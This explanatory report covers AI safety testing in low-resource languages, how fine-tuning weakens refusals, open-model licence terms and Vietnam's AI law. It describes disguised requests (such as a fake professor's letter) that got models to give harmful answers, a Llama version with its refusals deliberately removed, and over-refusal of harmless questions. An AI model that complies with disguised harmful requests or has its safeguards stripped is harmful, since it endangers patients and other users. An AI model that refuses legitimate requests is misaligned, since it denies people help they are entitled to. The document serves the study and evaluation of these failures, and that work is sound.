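Poor comprehension only partly explains why models refuse fewer harmful requests in languages with little text on the web. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three chat models with 7 to 9 billion weights in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the ten languages with the most text on the web, but 43.9% in the six with the least, which included Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba. In those six languages, the models' hidden states still separated harmful requests from harmless ones, and strengthening that signal restored many of the refusals. Cao and colleagues found a similar pattern after harmless fine-tuning.

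This suggests a repair that needs few examples. Aziz and colleagues used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each language to adjust when the program should strengthen the signal. A small team could find that many in Luganda. In the six languages, the models refused harmful requests about 34 percentage points more often than harmless ones before the repair, and 54.5 points more often after it. But the study counted refusals, not harmful answers, so it doesn't show how often the models would have helped a wrongdoer when they failed to refuse.

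### Fluent and unsafe in Indonesia

The objection that the models couldn't write the language is weaker for the Indonesian results. In *IndoSafety*, Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) tested ten models in formal and colloquial Indonesian and, where a model supported them, in Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. They translated and adapted English safety requests, then added their own about ethnic stereotypes, religion, separatism, the supernatural and the national ideology, Pancasila. They used a model to expand the local set from 321 examples to 1,042, and a person checked every request.

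Sailor2, a model made for Southeast Asia, was the least safe. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which judged the answers, marked 40.2% of Sailor2's as unsafe in formal Indonesian, 39.2% in Javanese and 35.6% in Sundanese. Sailor2 mostly answered in the language of the question.

SahabatAI, an Indonesian model, offers a closer comparison because its makers built it by further training Google's Gemma 2 9B. SahabatAI gave unsafe answers to 13.6% of the formal Indonesian requests, compared with 4.4% for Google's chat version of Gemma. In Sundanese, SahabatAI's rate was 34.8%. Not all regional models are this unsafe. SeaLLMs-v3, also made for Southeast Asia, had a rate of 7.2% in formal Indonesian and 14.0% in Javanese.

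"Unsafe" has a broad meaning in these figures. For misinformation, the judge, GPT-4o, marked an answer unsafe if it dealt with a topic best left to a doctor or lawyer, so a useful health assistant would routinely fail. An answer also failed if it presented supernatural claims without explaining that science has not proved them. Sailor2's answers averaged over 2,100 characters, about four times as long as those of SeaLLMs-v3 or SahabatAI, so they contained more text that could be judged unsafe. GPT-4o's verdicts agreed well with human ones in formal and colloquial Indonesian, but the team did not check them in the local languages.

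### Gains from training on the new data

Azmi and colleagues then fine-tuned Sailor2 with LoRA on about 2,000 harmful requests in formal Indonesian, each paired with a safe answer from GPT-4o. They held back a fifth of the pairs to check the training. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers among 500 other requests.

| | Formal Indonesian | Colloquial Indonesian | Javanese | Sundanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
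| Before training | 40.2 | 32.8 | 39.2 | 35.6 |
| After training | 7.0 | 5.8 | 9.0 | 9.0 |

The safety repair carried over to Javanese and Sundanese, which were absent from the training data, while scores on Indonesian exams and reasoning tests barely changed. This is good news for firms that can find safety examples only in a national language. But both languages are related to Indonesian, and most of their speakers also use it. The result is therefore weak evidence that training in Swahili would make a model's answers safer in Lugbara, an unrelated language. The team also didn't test harmless questions that sound dangerous, so some of the improvement could be over-refusal.

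The AfriGuard data produced smaller gains. Azime and colleagues fine-tuned Tiny Aya Earth, a sibling of the Tiny Aya model in the previous section, on pairs of requests and suitable answers. Its safety score in African languages rose from 50.3 to 68.7. An AfriqueQwen model with 4 billion weights rose from 50.5 to 73.9, but its score for understanding local culture fell from 58.2 to 47.8. When the team instead trained the AfriqueQwen model to state a safety label and a category before each answer, its safety score fell to 38.5. A firm that used this format without testing the result would have made its assistant less safe without knowing it. Grok generated both the test requests and most of the training material, so the gains may be smaller with real users.

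Azime and colleagues also trained a guard model with 270 million weights, small enough to run on cheap hardware. They describe it as competitive with Google's ShieldGemma 9B, which is over 30 times larger. But ShieldGemma 9B averaged only 53.1% on AfriGuard's safe-or-unsafe task in African languages. The team's separate refusal detector scored above 90%, compared with less than 70% for an existing one. However, its training data paired every harmful request with a refusal and every harmless request with a helpful answer. The detector could therefore have scored well by judging only the request, in which case it would report a refusal even when a model had complied with a harmful request. A firm should test it on harmful answers before relying on it.

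In Hausa, Lemofouet and colleagues improved the writing but increased refusals. After training on 10,000 examples, Qwen2.5-7B gave answers of at least medium quality to 45% of the harmful requests, but it also wrongly refused 24.5% of harmless ones, up from 9.6%. A further round of DPO, the method Sunbird used to reduce loops, cut the wrongful refusals to 11% but made the answers as garbled as they were before training. The team attributes this to DPO itself, but the scores and sample answers are so close to those of the untrained model that a software fault, such as failing to load the first round of training, seems at least as likely. Gemini also judged facts poorly, rating one answer helpful and high in quality although it described the millet dish as an animal welfare organisation.

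### Tests of newer models

IndoSafety tested models from 2025 or earlier, and other tests have since covered their successors. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) compares 20 models, including Gemma 3 and SEA-LION v4, part of a regional model family, as safety classifiers in Southeast Asian languages. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) reports safety scores for that family's latest versions in the region's languages, though these scores come from the model's own developers.

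*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 10 leading models and 27 local ones with requests tailored to ten countries, including Indonesia. The purpose of each request was disguised, for instance with a fake letter from a professor, and GPT-5.4 gave harmful or partly harmful answers to 47.1% of them on average. This rate is not comparable with IndoSafety's rates, because IndoSafety used undisguised requests. Local models that gave fewer harmful answers tended to give more irrelevant or incoherent ones (a correlation of −0.81). This is partly because an answer counted in one group cannot be counted in the other, but it fits the pattern in Hausa and Yoruba.

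### Who made the tests, and who could use them

Universities and volunteer research networks did most of this work. AfriGuard's team came largely from Masakhane, a network of African language researchers, and from universities in several countries. It employed 30 annotators and 10 coordinators, with support from the Lacuna Fund, which pays for datasets, and Google.org, Google's charity. Researchers at the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Cameroon led the Hausa and Yoruba studies, and computing costs limited the Yoruba team's choice of models. IndoSafety came from Universitas Indonesia and a university in Abu Dhabi. None of the four papers lists a regulator, Alibaba or Meta as a funder, though several tested Alibaba or Meta models.

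The clinic in Nairobi could start with AfriGuard, which is public and has 982 Swahili test requests. About half are harmless, so the clinic can also measure how often a model refuses requests it should answer. TukaBench also covers Swahili and has an open licence. The Hausa team plans to release its data only for research, and the Yoruba team has not yet released its requests.

Only one of AfriGuard's ten categories covers dangerous advice, so the clinic would still need its own medical test requests. It would also need a model that can reliably judge the answers. When Azime and colleagues tested models as judges on harmful requests in African languages, 71% of Claude Fable 5's judgements failed or were blocked, compared with 36% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's. GPT-5.6 Sol almost always completed the task, and reviewers in three languages agreed with 87% to 96% of its labels. But the reviewers were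 checking existing labels, which makes agreement more likely than if they had labelled the answers themselves. The judge's instructions for cultural fit also asked whether "a Nigerian" would respond this way, which doesn't suit answers in Amharic, a language spoken mainly in Ethiopia.

None of these tests sets a pass mark, so somebody would have to decide how many harmful answers, wrongful refusals and garbled replies a health assistant may give. AfriGuard's test requests are also public, so a firm could train its model on them, or they could accidentally end up in a future Qwen model's training data. A regulator would need unpublished requests and paid readers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes several countries' joint attempt to develop a common method. It recommends testing the automatic judge by varying the model, the wording of its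 instructions and their language.

Many languages have no safety test. *SEA-Guard* (2026), a guard model for eight Southeast Asian languages, leaves out Khmer and Lao because it had no benchmark for checking them. It reports that the region has over 700 other languages and dialects that it does not cover. Uganda's regulators could use an existing Swahili test, but they would have to commission one in Acholi.

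## What model licences require of the firm that adapts a model

None of these tests comes with a pass mark, so the clinic in Nairobi might check its model's licence to find out what it has to do. A licence is the model maker's permission to copy, change and use the weights, and the maker can attach conditions to it. Apache 2.0, Meta's Llama licences, Cohere's licence for Tiny Aya and the terms of Nigeria's N-ATLaS model differ a good deal, but none requires a firm to test a fine-tuned model for harmful answers or to preserve its refusals.

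### Permissive licences

Qwen3 is released under the *Apache License, Version 2.0*, which the Apache Software Foundation approved in 2004 for ordinary software. It lets anyone use, modify and sell the model for any purpose. A scammer who uses Qwen3 to write phishing emails does not breach the licence, though they may be breaking criminal law.

Anyone who passes the weights on must include the licence, keep the copyright notices and mark the files they changed. This is easy to do. OpenDatalab (2025), a project of a Shanghai laboratory, credited Alibaba and stated the licence for its own Qwen3 derivative in 35 words. A clinic that only uses the model to answer WhatsApp messages keeps the weights on its own machine, so the licence doesn't require it to tell patients that it uses Qwen.

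The *Apache License* offers the work "as is" and makes the user "solely responsible for determining the appropriateness of using" it. That puts the risk on the firm without requiring it to check anything. A clinic that never considers whether the model suits its patients may be careless, but it has not breached the licence. The MIT licence, another common permissive licence, has much the same effect.

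Google and Meta both moved to Apache 2.0 in 2026. Google's older *Gemma Terms of Use* included a binding list of prohibited uses. Its *Gemma 4* (2026) announced the first Gemma models under Apache 2.0 and promoted the change as freeing developers from having to "navigate prescriptive terms of service". Meta used the same licence in August for a new 30-billion-parameter model, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026).

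*Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) summarises reporting that Meta made that change while trying to win developers back from Chinese rivals. If so, competition gives model makers a reason to drop any licence condition, including those meant for safety. A maker that added a duty to test would probably lose some small firms to one that didn't.

Google still applies its list of prohibited uses when people access Gemma 4 through its servers. A reply to Dawid_M in the thread *GEMMA API. Important question* on Google's developer forum distinguishes this from downloading the weights. Google has therefore kept its restrictions where it can best monitor use.

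Not every Qwen model is under Apache 2.0. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* describes a $50 million threshold above which users of the larger model must negotiate with Alibaba or move to its cloud service. This commercial condition does not address safety. Terms can also change after release. bluelike's *Update LICENSE* replaced the 202-line Apache text on one Qwen model's page with a different 51-line text. Apache's copyright permission is irrevocable, so a firm that downloaded a model before such a change has good reason to keep a dated copy of the licence.

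### Licences that restrict use

Meta's own licence for Llama, the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025), lets a firm use the model commercially without paying but requires it to follow Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*. The policy forbids the firm to use the model, or let others use it, for many purposes, including fraud, harassment, discrimination in lending, unlicensed medical practice, and activities that risk death or injury, such as self-harm.

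Cohere licenses Tiny Aya only for non-commercial use, which it defines as use not primarily intended for commercial advantage or payment. Cohere Labs' *Model Card for tiny-aya-base* requires people to give their name, affiliation and country and tick a box promising to respect that limit before they download the model. In *Question*, posted on another Cohere Labs model page, mrfakename asked whether a business could still use the outputs. Someone from Cohere Labs replied that the limit covered both hosting the model and using its outputs.

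Nikkumbh and colleagues used a Tiny Aya model to imitate a business's support assistant. A real business would need Cohere's permission to do this, and a clinic that charges its patients probably would too. The non-commercial limit is strict, but it has little to do with safety, because a charity can meet it without testing its chatbot and a company can't meet it even if it has tested its assistant in five languages.

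Cohere Labs also has an acceptable use policy, with a shorter list than Meta's. The terms of use on Tiny Aya's model card describe it as a 111-billion-weight model, but it has 3.35 billion weights. Cohere seems to have copied the terms from another card without much checking.

The table sets out the clauses most relevant to safety.

| | Apache 2.0 (Qwen3, Gemma 4) | Llama 4 | Tiny Aya |
|---|---|---|---|
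| Forbidden uses | None | Meta's long list | Commercial use, and Cohere Labs' shorter list |
| What the firm passes on with the model | Licence, notices, marks on changed files | Licence, a notice, the label "Built with Llama" | Credit, a note of any changes, the licence or a link to it |
| Warranty | None | None | None |
| Losses the maker refuses to cover | All, as far as the law allows | Lost profits and indirect losses | All, as far as the law allows |
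| Indemnity (a promise to cover the maker's losses) | Only if the firm offers its own customers a warranty or accepts extra liability | Covers any outsider's claim arising from the firm's use | None |
| Termination | Patent rights end if the firm brings a patent suit over the model | Meta may end the licence for any breach | Automatic on breach, but reversed if the firm fixes the breach within 30 days of discovering it |
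| Governing law | Not stated | California | Not stated |
| Duty to test, or to keep refusals | None | None | None |

### A Llama assistant in Nairobi

The clinic could build its assistant on Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on a modest computer. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) has nearly the same clauses as the Llama 4 licence. The clinic would accept the licence by clicking a button or by using the model, and its contract would be with Meta Platforms, Inc., the American parent company.

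The clinic has to display "Built with Llama" prominently on its website, in the app or in its documentation, and supply a copy of the licence. If it publishes its fine-tuned model, the name must begin with "Llama". Meta explains in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* that a mention on the last page of a four-page article would not be prominent enough. It gives no comparable detail about safety, such as how often an assistant may comply with a harmful request. So the clinic would breach the licence by omitting the label, but not merely because its assistant now refused a third fewer harmful requests.

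That loss is realistic, since Seth and colleagues saw one of about the same size when they fine-tuned this model on medical consultations. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Acceptable Use Policy*, like the Llama 4 version, bans any action "to intentionally circumvent or remove" safety measures, which is the clause that comes closest to covering such a case. A developer who deliberately removed the model's refusals would breach it, but the clinic would not, because it only meant to teach the model about appointments.

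The outcome is less clear if the clinic tested the assistant, saw the drop and launched anyway. Meta could argue that the clinic had chosen to run the model without its safeguards, and the clinic could answer that it had never tried to remove them. Meta's policy for Chameleon, a different model, banned the removal of safety measures but left out the word "intentionally". That wording might also cover accidental damage, although a firm would still have no instructions for finding such damage.

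Meta also forbids firms to "fail to appropriately disclose to end users any known dangers" of their systems. This rule is useful when a clinic has tested its assistant, but a clinic that never tests has fewer known dangers to disclose. Meta could reply that any developer should know the general risk from published research, but the clause still doesn't require firms to look for dangers.

The list of forbidden uses does apply to the clinic, but it's unclear how. If the assistant gives a teenager a method of suicide, Meta could say that the clinic allowed someone to use Llama for self-harm, which would put the clinic in breach however carefully it had tested the assistant. The list also includes "regulated/controlled substances", which could cover morphine and other medicines that a clinic has good reason to discuss. A nurse would probably assume that Meta meant drug dealing, but the policy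 doesn't include that limit.

Swahili is not among the eight languages that Meta officially supports in Llama 3.2. Meta's FAQ allows developers to fine-tune the model for other languages if they follow the licence and the acceptable use policy. In its model card for Llama 4, Meta adds that developers are responsible for making sure such use is safe. That is closer to a duty to test in Swahili than anything in the licence. But *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) points out that model cards, unlike acceptable use policies, are not legally binding. The Llama licence incorporates the acceptable use policy but not the model card.

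### What an injured patient could claim

A patient who takes a dangerous dose on the assistant's advice has no contract with Meta. She normally could not sue the clinic for breaking Meta's policy, because the clinic made that promise only to Meta. Her claim would have to rest on general law, such as negligence, consumer protection or medical regulation, though her lawyer might cite the policy as evidence of what a careful firm would do.

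She also never agreed to Meta's disclaimers, so they would not by themselves stop her from suing Meta. She would still need a legal basis for the claim, a court willing to hear it, and proof that Meta's conduct caused the harm even though the clinic had changed the model. The Llama licence requires disputes under the agreement to go to Californian courts, but it cannot determine where an outsider brings a different kind of claim.

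The indemnity matters if she does sue Meta. The clinic has promised to "indemnify and hold harmless" Meta against any third party's claim arising from the clinic's use of Llama. Taken literally, the clinic would have to pay Meta's legal costs and any damages, even if Meta was partly at fault. A court might limit such a broad promise. Meta also left the indemnity out of the clauses that expressly survive termination, so the clinic could argue that it doesn't cover a claim made after Meta has ended the licence.

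A clinic with four employees could not pay a large award, so Meta would bear its own costs and the patient might get nothing from the clinic. The indemnity therefore gives Meta little protection against claims involving the smallest firms, but it could still ruin a firm that has some savings. If the clinic had chosen Qwen3, it would not have had to indemnify Alibaba unless it offered its own customers a warranty, but the patient's position would be much the same.

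The only thing the Llama licence gives a person harmed by an assistant built on Llama is the "Built with Llama" label, which lets that person or an inspector identify the company whose model it uses. Someone harmed by a chatbot built on Qwen3 may have no way of finding this out, because Apache 2.0 does not require such a label for a service that keeps its weights private.

### Nigeria's N-ATLaS adds its own terms

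Local developers can also write their own terms. In September 2025, Nigeria's communications minister, Bosun Tijani, presented N-ATLaS, a set of language and speech models for Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Nigerian-accented English. TechCabal, an African technology publication, reported that the ministry developed it with Awarri, a start-up in Lagos.

*N-ATLaS-LLM* is a fine-tuned version of Llama. Awarri Technologies' model card lists Llama-3 8B as the base, but the card's technical details fit Llama 3.1 better, since they give a maximum input of 131,072 tokens and Meta built Llama 3 for about 8,000. Meta's licence terms come with the model in either case.

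Awarri and the ministry added terms that partly resemble Meta's. The terms ban fraud, disinformation, surveillance, military use and "harmful" applications, and exclude any warranty or liability. Anyone who publishes a modified version must use the same terms, and a renamed version must carry the words "Powered by Awarri". Disputes go first to mediation under Nigeria's justice ministry and then to Nigerian courts, which a firm in Lagos can reach far more easily than a court in California.

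One term, which has no counterpart in Meta's licence, requires users to "ensure transparent reporting of accuracy, bias, and limitations". A firm can hardly report its assistant's accuracy without measuring it, so this term comes closest to a testing duty of any in these licences. But it doesn't mention harmful requests or specify what the report should contain or who should receive it.

Awarri also limits each organisation to 1,000 active users in any 30-day period, unless it obtains a commercial licence. Meta requires a separate licence too, but only from companies with more than 700 million monthly users. Awarri's cap seems to have a commercial purpose, but it could help with safety. It keeps free deployments small, and organisations that want larger ones have to contact Awarri and the ministry, who could then ask for test results. The cap is also somewhat at odds with the model card,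 which recommends the model for government services.

The card has no harm test of its own. Awarri fine-tuned the model on roughly 918,000 instruction examples, more than 500 times as many as Cao and colleagues used in each of their runs. General instruction data weakened refusals most often in those runs. However, Awarri says it filtered out toxic content, and some of its examples may contain refusals. Human raters gave the model 1.11 out of 5 for "bias/fairness" in Hausa and 4.01 in Igbo. It is unclear from the card whether a low score means little bias or little fairness, but the card lists bias among the limitations.

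The card also does not mention Meta's licence, although the model's files may include a copy. Meta's terms for Llama 3 require anyone who passes on the model to keep a notice and anyone who uses it to follow Meta's policy. Awarri can add conditions for its own changes, but it cannot release others from Meta's terms. A firm that builds on N-ATLaS therefore probably has obligations to both Awarri and Meta, but may know only about those to Awarri.

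The developers of Bode, a Portuguese-language version of Llama 2, explain in the *Bode Acceptable Use Policy* that they adopted Meta's policy because they had fine-tuned Meta's model. They reprinted Meta's list of forbidden uses with Bode's name in place of Llama's.

Even a complete set of documents would not require a Nigerian firm to preserve a model's refusals of harmful requests. Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* has no clause on removing safety measures, so deliberately removing them from Llama 3 would not in itself breach that policy.

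### Who would notice a breach, and who could act on it

Use restrictions let a model maker govern what happens after release only if it learns of breaches. Meta's FAQ states that the company cannot see the inputs or outputs of a downloaded Llama model unless someone sends or publishes them. Meta therefore depends on patients, employees, journalists or competitors to report breaches, and it provides an email address for this. A patient in Nairobi is unlikely to know that the address exists or that the advice she received might break a contract.

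Cohere and Awarri collect contact details from people who download their models, so they know whom they could question. But a download form doesn't show what happened afterwards, so only the firm that adapted N-ATLaS would know that its chatbot had passed 1,000 users.

Once the maker knows of a breach, it can sue or end the licence. To sue, Meta would have to bring a contract claim in California against the clinic and then persuade a Kenyan court to enforce the judgment, spending far more than it could recover from a small firm. Ending the licence is cheaper and obliges the clinic to delete the model, but Meta cannot delete the clinic's copy, so a clinic that ignored the notice could keep its assistant running.

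Cohere's licence ends automatically on a breach, but comes back if the user fixes the problem within 30 days of discovering it. Weakened refusals are not in themselves a breach of Cohere's terms, so the rule doesn't apply to them. If they were, this gentler rule might suit accidental damage better, because a firm that found its model's refusals had weakened could repair the model in that time.

There is little public evidence of enforcement. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reported that only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies, and only two gave users any justification when they enforced them. Those figures come from a 2023 survey that included makers of closed models, who can at least suspend an account. A company may also enforce its terms privately, by asking a hosting site to take down a file or by writing to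 a developer who uses its model.

One example suggests that Meta doesn't catch every public breach of its policy. In January 2026, Han and Takahashi found a Llama version on Hugging Face whose developer had deliberately removed its refusals. If it was based on Llama 3.2 or later, the developer had broken Meta's policy and described the breach on a public page. A similar breach in a private clinic's assistant would be much harder to find.

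### Norms and buyers

Licences can still influence well-meaning firms, even if nobody sues. Most small developers have no lawyer or safety specialist, and Meta's policy gives them a free list of risks to consider. A founder who reads it learns that a health assistant must not practise medicine without a licence or pose as a human, and that patients should be told about its dangers. Bode's makers copied that list, and Awarri wrote its own. Stanford CRFM also credits developers with voluntarily banning many dangerous uses.

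This benefit depends on people reading the terms, and it will shrink if more makers follow Google and Meta to Apache 2.0. The lists also concern what people do with a model, so they can forbid a clinic to help anyone commit fraud but include no warning that training the model on appointment messages may have made it more willing to do so. The clinic could agree with every item and still launch an assistant with weakened refusals.

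For a buyer, a licence is more useful as a source of questions than as an assurance. A hospital considering the clinic's assistant can ask which model it uses, whose terms apply and what dangers the clinic knows about. It can then use its own contract to require the clinic to test the assistant in Swahili after each retraining and hand over the results. It would have a much better chance of enforcing that requirement than Meta has of enforcing its licence, because the hospital can read the answers its patients receive, withhold payment and go to a court in Nairobi.

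## Vietnam's AI law

A hospital can require its own supplier to test a model in Swahili or Vietnamese, but only a law can require this of every firm. Vietnam became the first country in Southeast Asia to bring a comprehensive AI law into force when Law 134/2025/QH15 took effect on 1 March 2026, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Vietnam can lead the way in AI regulatory system* (2026). India, by contrast, relies on voluntary guidelines. The Vietnamese law mentions fine-tuning in its definitions, so it covers local firms that adapt models, but it requires little of a firm that fine-tunes a foreign model into a health assistant.

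The law leaves most details to the government. Decree 142, in force since 1 May 2026, explains how to classify systems and report incidents. Decision 33, in force since 15 August, lists the high-risk systems.

### Four roles

The table summarises the four main roles and their duties, using the government's English translation of the law, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Numbers in brackets refer to its articles.

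| Role | Who holds it (3) | Main duties for any system | Main added duties for a high-risk system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Whoever designs, builds, trains, tests or fine-tunes all or part of a model or system, and directly controls the methods, training data or weights | Keep it safe and reliable; after a serious incident, repair, suspend or recall it and notify the authorities (12) | None specific to this role |
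| Provider | Whoever puts a system into circulation or use under its own name or brand, even if somebody else developed it | The same safety and incident duties (12); classify the system (10); make sure people know they are dealing with AI (11) | Assess the system before launch (13); manage risks, check data quality, keep records, allow for human oversight (14) |
| Deployer | Whoever uses a system under its control in professional, commercial or service work | Keep it safe in use (10); report serious incidents (12); label certain AI-made content (11) | Monitor it and let humans intervene (14); compensate people it harms, even if nobody broke a rule (29) |
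| User | Whoever interacts directly with a system or uses its outputs | Report serious incidents (12) | Follow the operating instructions (14) |

The law also defines an "affected person" as someone whose health, property or rights an AI system affects directly or indirectly. This includes people who never used the system, such as a child whose mother followed a chatbot's advice.

One organisation can apparently hold several roles. An October 2025 draft, VIBonline's *Du thao Luat Tri tue nhan tao v5.0* (2025), stated this explicitly and required such an organisation to fulfil the duties of each role. The final law omits the sentence, but its definitions overlap so much that the effect is probably the same.

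### Three risk classes and a list of 46 systems

Under Article 9, a high-risk system is one that could significantly harm people's lives, health or lawful interests, or the interests of the nation or the public. A medium-risk system is one that could confuse, influence or manipulate people because they don't realise they are dealing with AI or with content it produced. All other systems are low-risk.

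Under Article 6 of Decree 142, reprinted in Nam Dương's *How are artificial intelligence systems classified?*, an AI system is high-risk only if it appears on the prime minister's list. This makes the class considerably narrower than the law's Article 9 would suggest on its own, since that article would seem to include a health assistant because a wrong dose can kill.

That list has 46 entries, according to Viet Nam News' *Government releases list of 'high-risk' AI systems* (2026). Transport accounts for 31, ethnic affairs and religion for seven, education for three, healthcare and banking for two each, and court proceedings for one. Both healthcare entries concern surgery. The government's summary, VGP's *Gov't promulgates list of high-risk artificial intelligence systems* (2026), describes them as systems that assist surgery, surgical robots and other automatically controlled equipment.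 A chatbot that advises patients about medicines therefore doesn't appear to be on the list.

Many entries apply only when people rely on the AI's output without meaningful human review, according to *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) by the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins. The list thus concentrates on systems that act or decide by themselves. An assistant that only gives advice leaves the decision to the patient, which may be why the government left it out. But a patient who asks about a dose at midnight has no doctor reviewing the answer, so the distinction offers her little protection.

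The same start-up's other products might be on the list of high-risk systems, which includes software that approves loans by itself and systems that provide self-study material from "uncontrolled data sources". The second category could include a school tutor built on Qwen, because the start-up cannot control or inspect the data Alibaba trained the model on. It might instead include only tutors that draw on the open web. Under the broader reading, a history tutor would face much stricter rules than a medical assistant built on the same model.

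### A health assistant in Da Nang

Suppose a start-up in Da Nang downloads Qwen3-14B, fine-tunes it on Vietnamese medical consultations and offers the resulting assistant to patients under its own brand. The start-up is a developer because it fine-tunes the model and controls the training data. It is also a provider because the assistant carries its name, and a deployer because it runs the service. If a hospital ran the assistant instead, the hospital would be the deployer. It would probably also become a provider if it put its own name on the product.

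The start-up has to classify the assistant before launch, and the choice between medium and low risk is hard. Article 11 requires it to design the assistant so that patients know they are talking to AI. The start-up could then argue that nobody will mistake the assistant for a nurse, which would make it low-risk. The law firm Atsumi & Sakai's *Key Highlights of the Decree Implementing the Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds the medium-risk test broad and poorly defined. It suggests looking at whether a system deals directly with users or serves the public, and this assistant does both. A cautious founder would choose medium risk or ask the Ministry of Science and Technology for guidance, as Article 10 allows. If only the hospital's own staff used the assistant, the decree's exceptions for internal tools might make it low-risk.

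For a medium-risk assistant, the start-up must prepare a dossier describing its purpose, setting, affected users, main input data and risk-management measures. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) explains that the start-up then declares the result to the ministry through a national online portal, which automatically issues an identification code. The declaration needs no approval. The dossier needs only information that the start-up can lawfully obtain, so the start-up doesn't have to find out what is in Alibaba's training data. It can also reuse an impact assessment prepared under data protection law. For a low-risk assistant, the start-up would file nothing, though the law encourages it to publish basic information.

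Some duties apply in either class. If the assistant speaks its answers aloud, the start-up has to mark the audio in a machine-readable way. If a patient suffers serious harm, the start-up must preserve the logs and send a preliminary report within 72 hours in urgent cases, or five working days in others, and a fuller report within 15 days. Atsumi & Sakai read the decree as putting the reporting duty on the provider, and on the deployer only when nobody can reach the provider. The start-up is both, so it has to report either way.

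### No specific duty to test refusals

None of these steps requires the start-up to check whether fine-tuning weakened the model's refusals. Its dossier must describe how it manages risk, but an on-screen warning and a phone number for a nurse might be enough for that section.

Article 12 comes closest to a testing duty. It makes developers, providers, deployers and users responsible for ensuring safety and reliability, and for promptly finding and fixing faults that could cause harm. An inspector could argue that a firm that never tested its model after fine-tuning had not ensured its safety. But the article doesn't specify which tests to run, in what language, or what result counts as a pass. It is also hard to read as a technical standard because it places the same general duty on patients, as users.

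Reclassifying the assistant wouldn't reveal the problem either. Providers have to review a system's class after significant changes, and retraining might count as one. But the high-risk class depends on the list, and the medium-risk class depends on whether people recognise the system as AI. The assistant could therefore stay in the same class even if fine-tuning raised its compliance with harmful requests from 1% to 40%, as it did in some of Cao and colleagues' runs.

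Vietnam has written a more suitable duty for high-risk systems. Nam Dương's *How is the high-risk artificial intelligence system managed from May 2026?* also reprints the decree's Article 15, which requires a provider to identify risks, use suitable and representative test data, control the risks it finds, and review those measures when the model changes significantly. The duty applies only to systems on the high-risk list, but a firm whose assistant was listed could reasonably satisfy it by testing the assistant in Vietnamese after every retraining.

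The government could close this gap without amending the law. Article 6 calls for stricter risk management in healthcare, with attention to patient safety and reliability in real conditions. It also requires ministries to write detailed rules for their own sectors. The Ministry of Health could therefore require any assistant that advises patients to be tested for harmful answers and over-refusal. Alternatively, the prime minister could add such assistants to the high-risk list, but then all the other high-risk duties would apply too.

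### What reaches Alibaba

Alibaba trained Qwen and chose its data, so it fits the definition of a developer. But Article 2 covers foreign organisations only if they take part in AI activities "in Viet Nam". It is unclear whether a company does so by posting weights on a website that people in Da Nang can open. Atsumi & Sakai find the phrase ambiguous even for foreign companies that sell AI services directly to Vietnamese customers, which is a much closer connection to the country than posting weights online.

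If the law does cover Alibaba, the duty to repair, suspend or recall a dangerous system would be difficult to apply, because only the start-up could switch off its copy.

Alibaba is probably not the provider of the health assistant, since the assistant carries the start-up's name. It may not be a provider at all when it releases only weights, because a provider puts an AI *system* into circulation, and the decree's classification rules exclude models unless they form part of a particular system. That suggests the start-up is the first company that has to do the paperwork. But the law doesn't explicitly rule out treating a downloadable chat model as a system, so a regulator could try to argue that it is one.

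The law's rules for foreign companies don't cover the maker of a model used in someone else's medium-risk assistant. Article 14 requires a foreign provider of a high-risk system to have a legal contact in Vietnam, and also a commercial presence or authorised representative if the system requires outside certification. The government consulted on a further requirement for local operations but left it out of the final decree, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines concerning local operations requirement in decree implementing Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

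Earlier drafts came closer to dividing the duty between model makers and the firms that build on their models. VIBonline's *Du thao Luat Tri tue nhan tao v2.0* (2025) defined general-purpose models and the "downstream applications" that firms create by integrating or fine-tuning them. *Vietnam's new draft AI law eases compliance burdens for foreign firms* (Dinh, 2025) reported that the drafters had cut the obligations on general-purpose models by late November. The final law defines neither term and has no equivalent of the EU's rule on when a firm that modifies a model takes over its maker's duties.

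The law also requires the provider of a high-risk system to tell the deployer about known risks and safe operating conditions. It doesn't require developers to give providers similar information, so Alibaba need not tell the start-up that fine-tuning can weaken refusals.

The law gives open-source releases no special treatment. The same early draft's definition of a provider excluded people who release open-source AI non-commercially, but the final definition does not. Article 18 mentions open-source code only as something for the state to promote. A Vietnamese non-profit that published a model, as Sunbird did with Sunflower, might therefore count as a provider if a regulator decided that the model's weights were a system. The start-up in Da Nang would not have benefited from the exception, because it sells a service.

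### Compensation and penalties

Article 29 contains the law's most generous rule for victims. If a high-risk system causes damage even though everyone followed the rules, the deployer must compensate the victim. The deployer is exempt only if the victim intentionally caused all the damage, or in some cases of force majeure or emergency. After compensating the victim, the deployer can seek reimbursement from the provider or developer, subject to any agreement between them. Conventus Law compares this with product liability, in which the party closest to the harm pays first, and adds that developers are not automatically liable.

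This spares the victim from working out which company in the supply chain caused the fault, but it applies only to high-risk systems, such as surgical robots. A patient who takes a dangerous dose on the chatbot's advice has to show that somebody broke the law or find another basis for a claim in civil law. Showing a breach could be difficult because the law requires so little of a medium-risk assistant.

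A deployer that had to pay under this rule might recover nothing from the model maker, because a Vietnamese court might treat the disclaimer in Qwen3's Apache licence as an agreement between the two.

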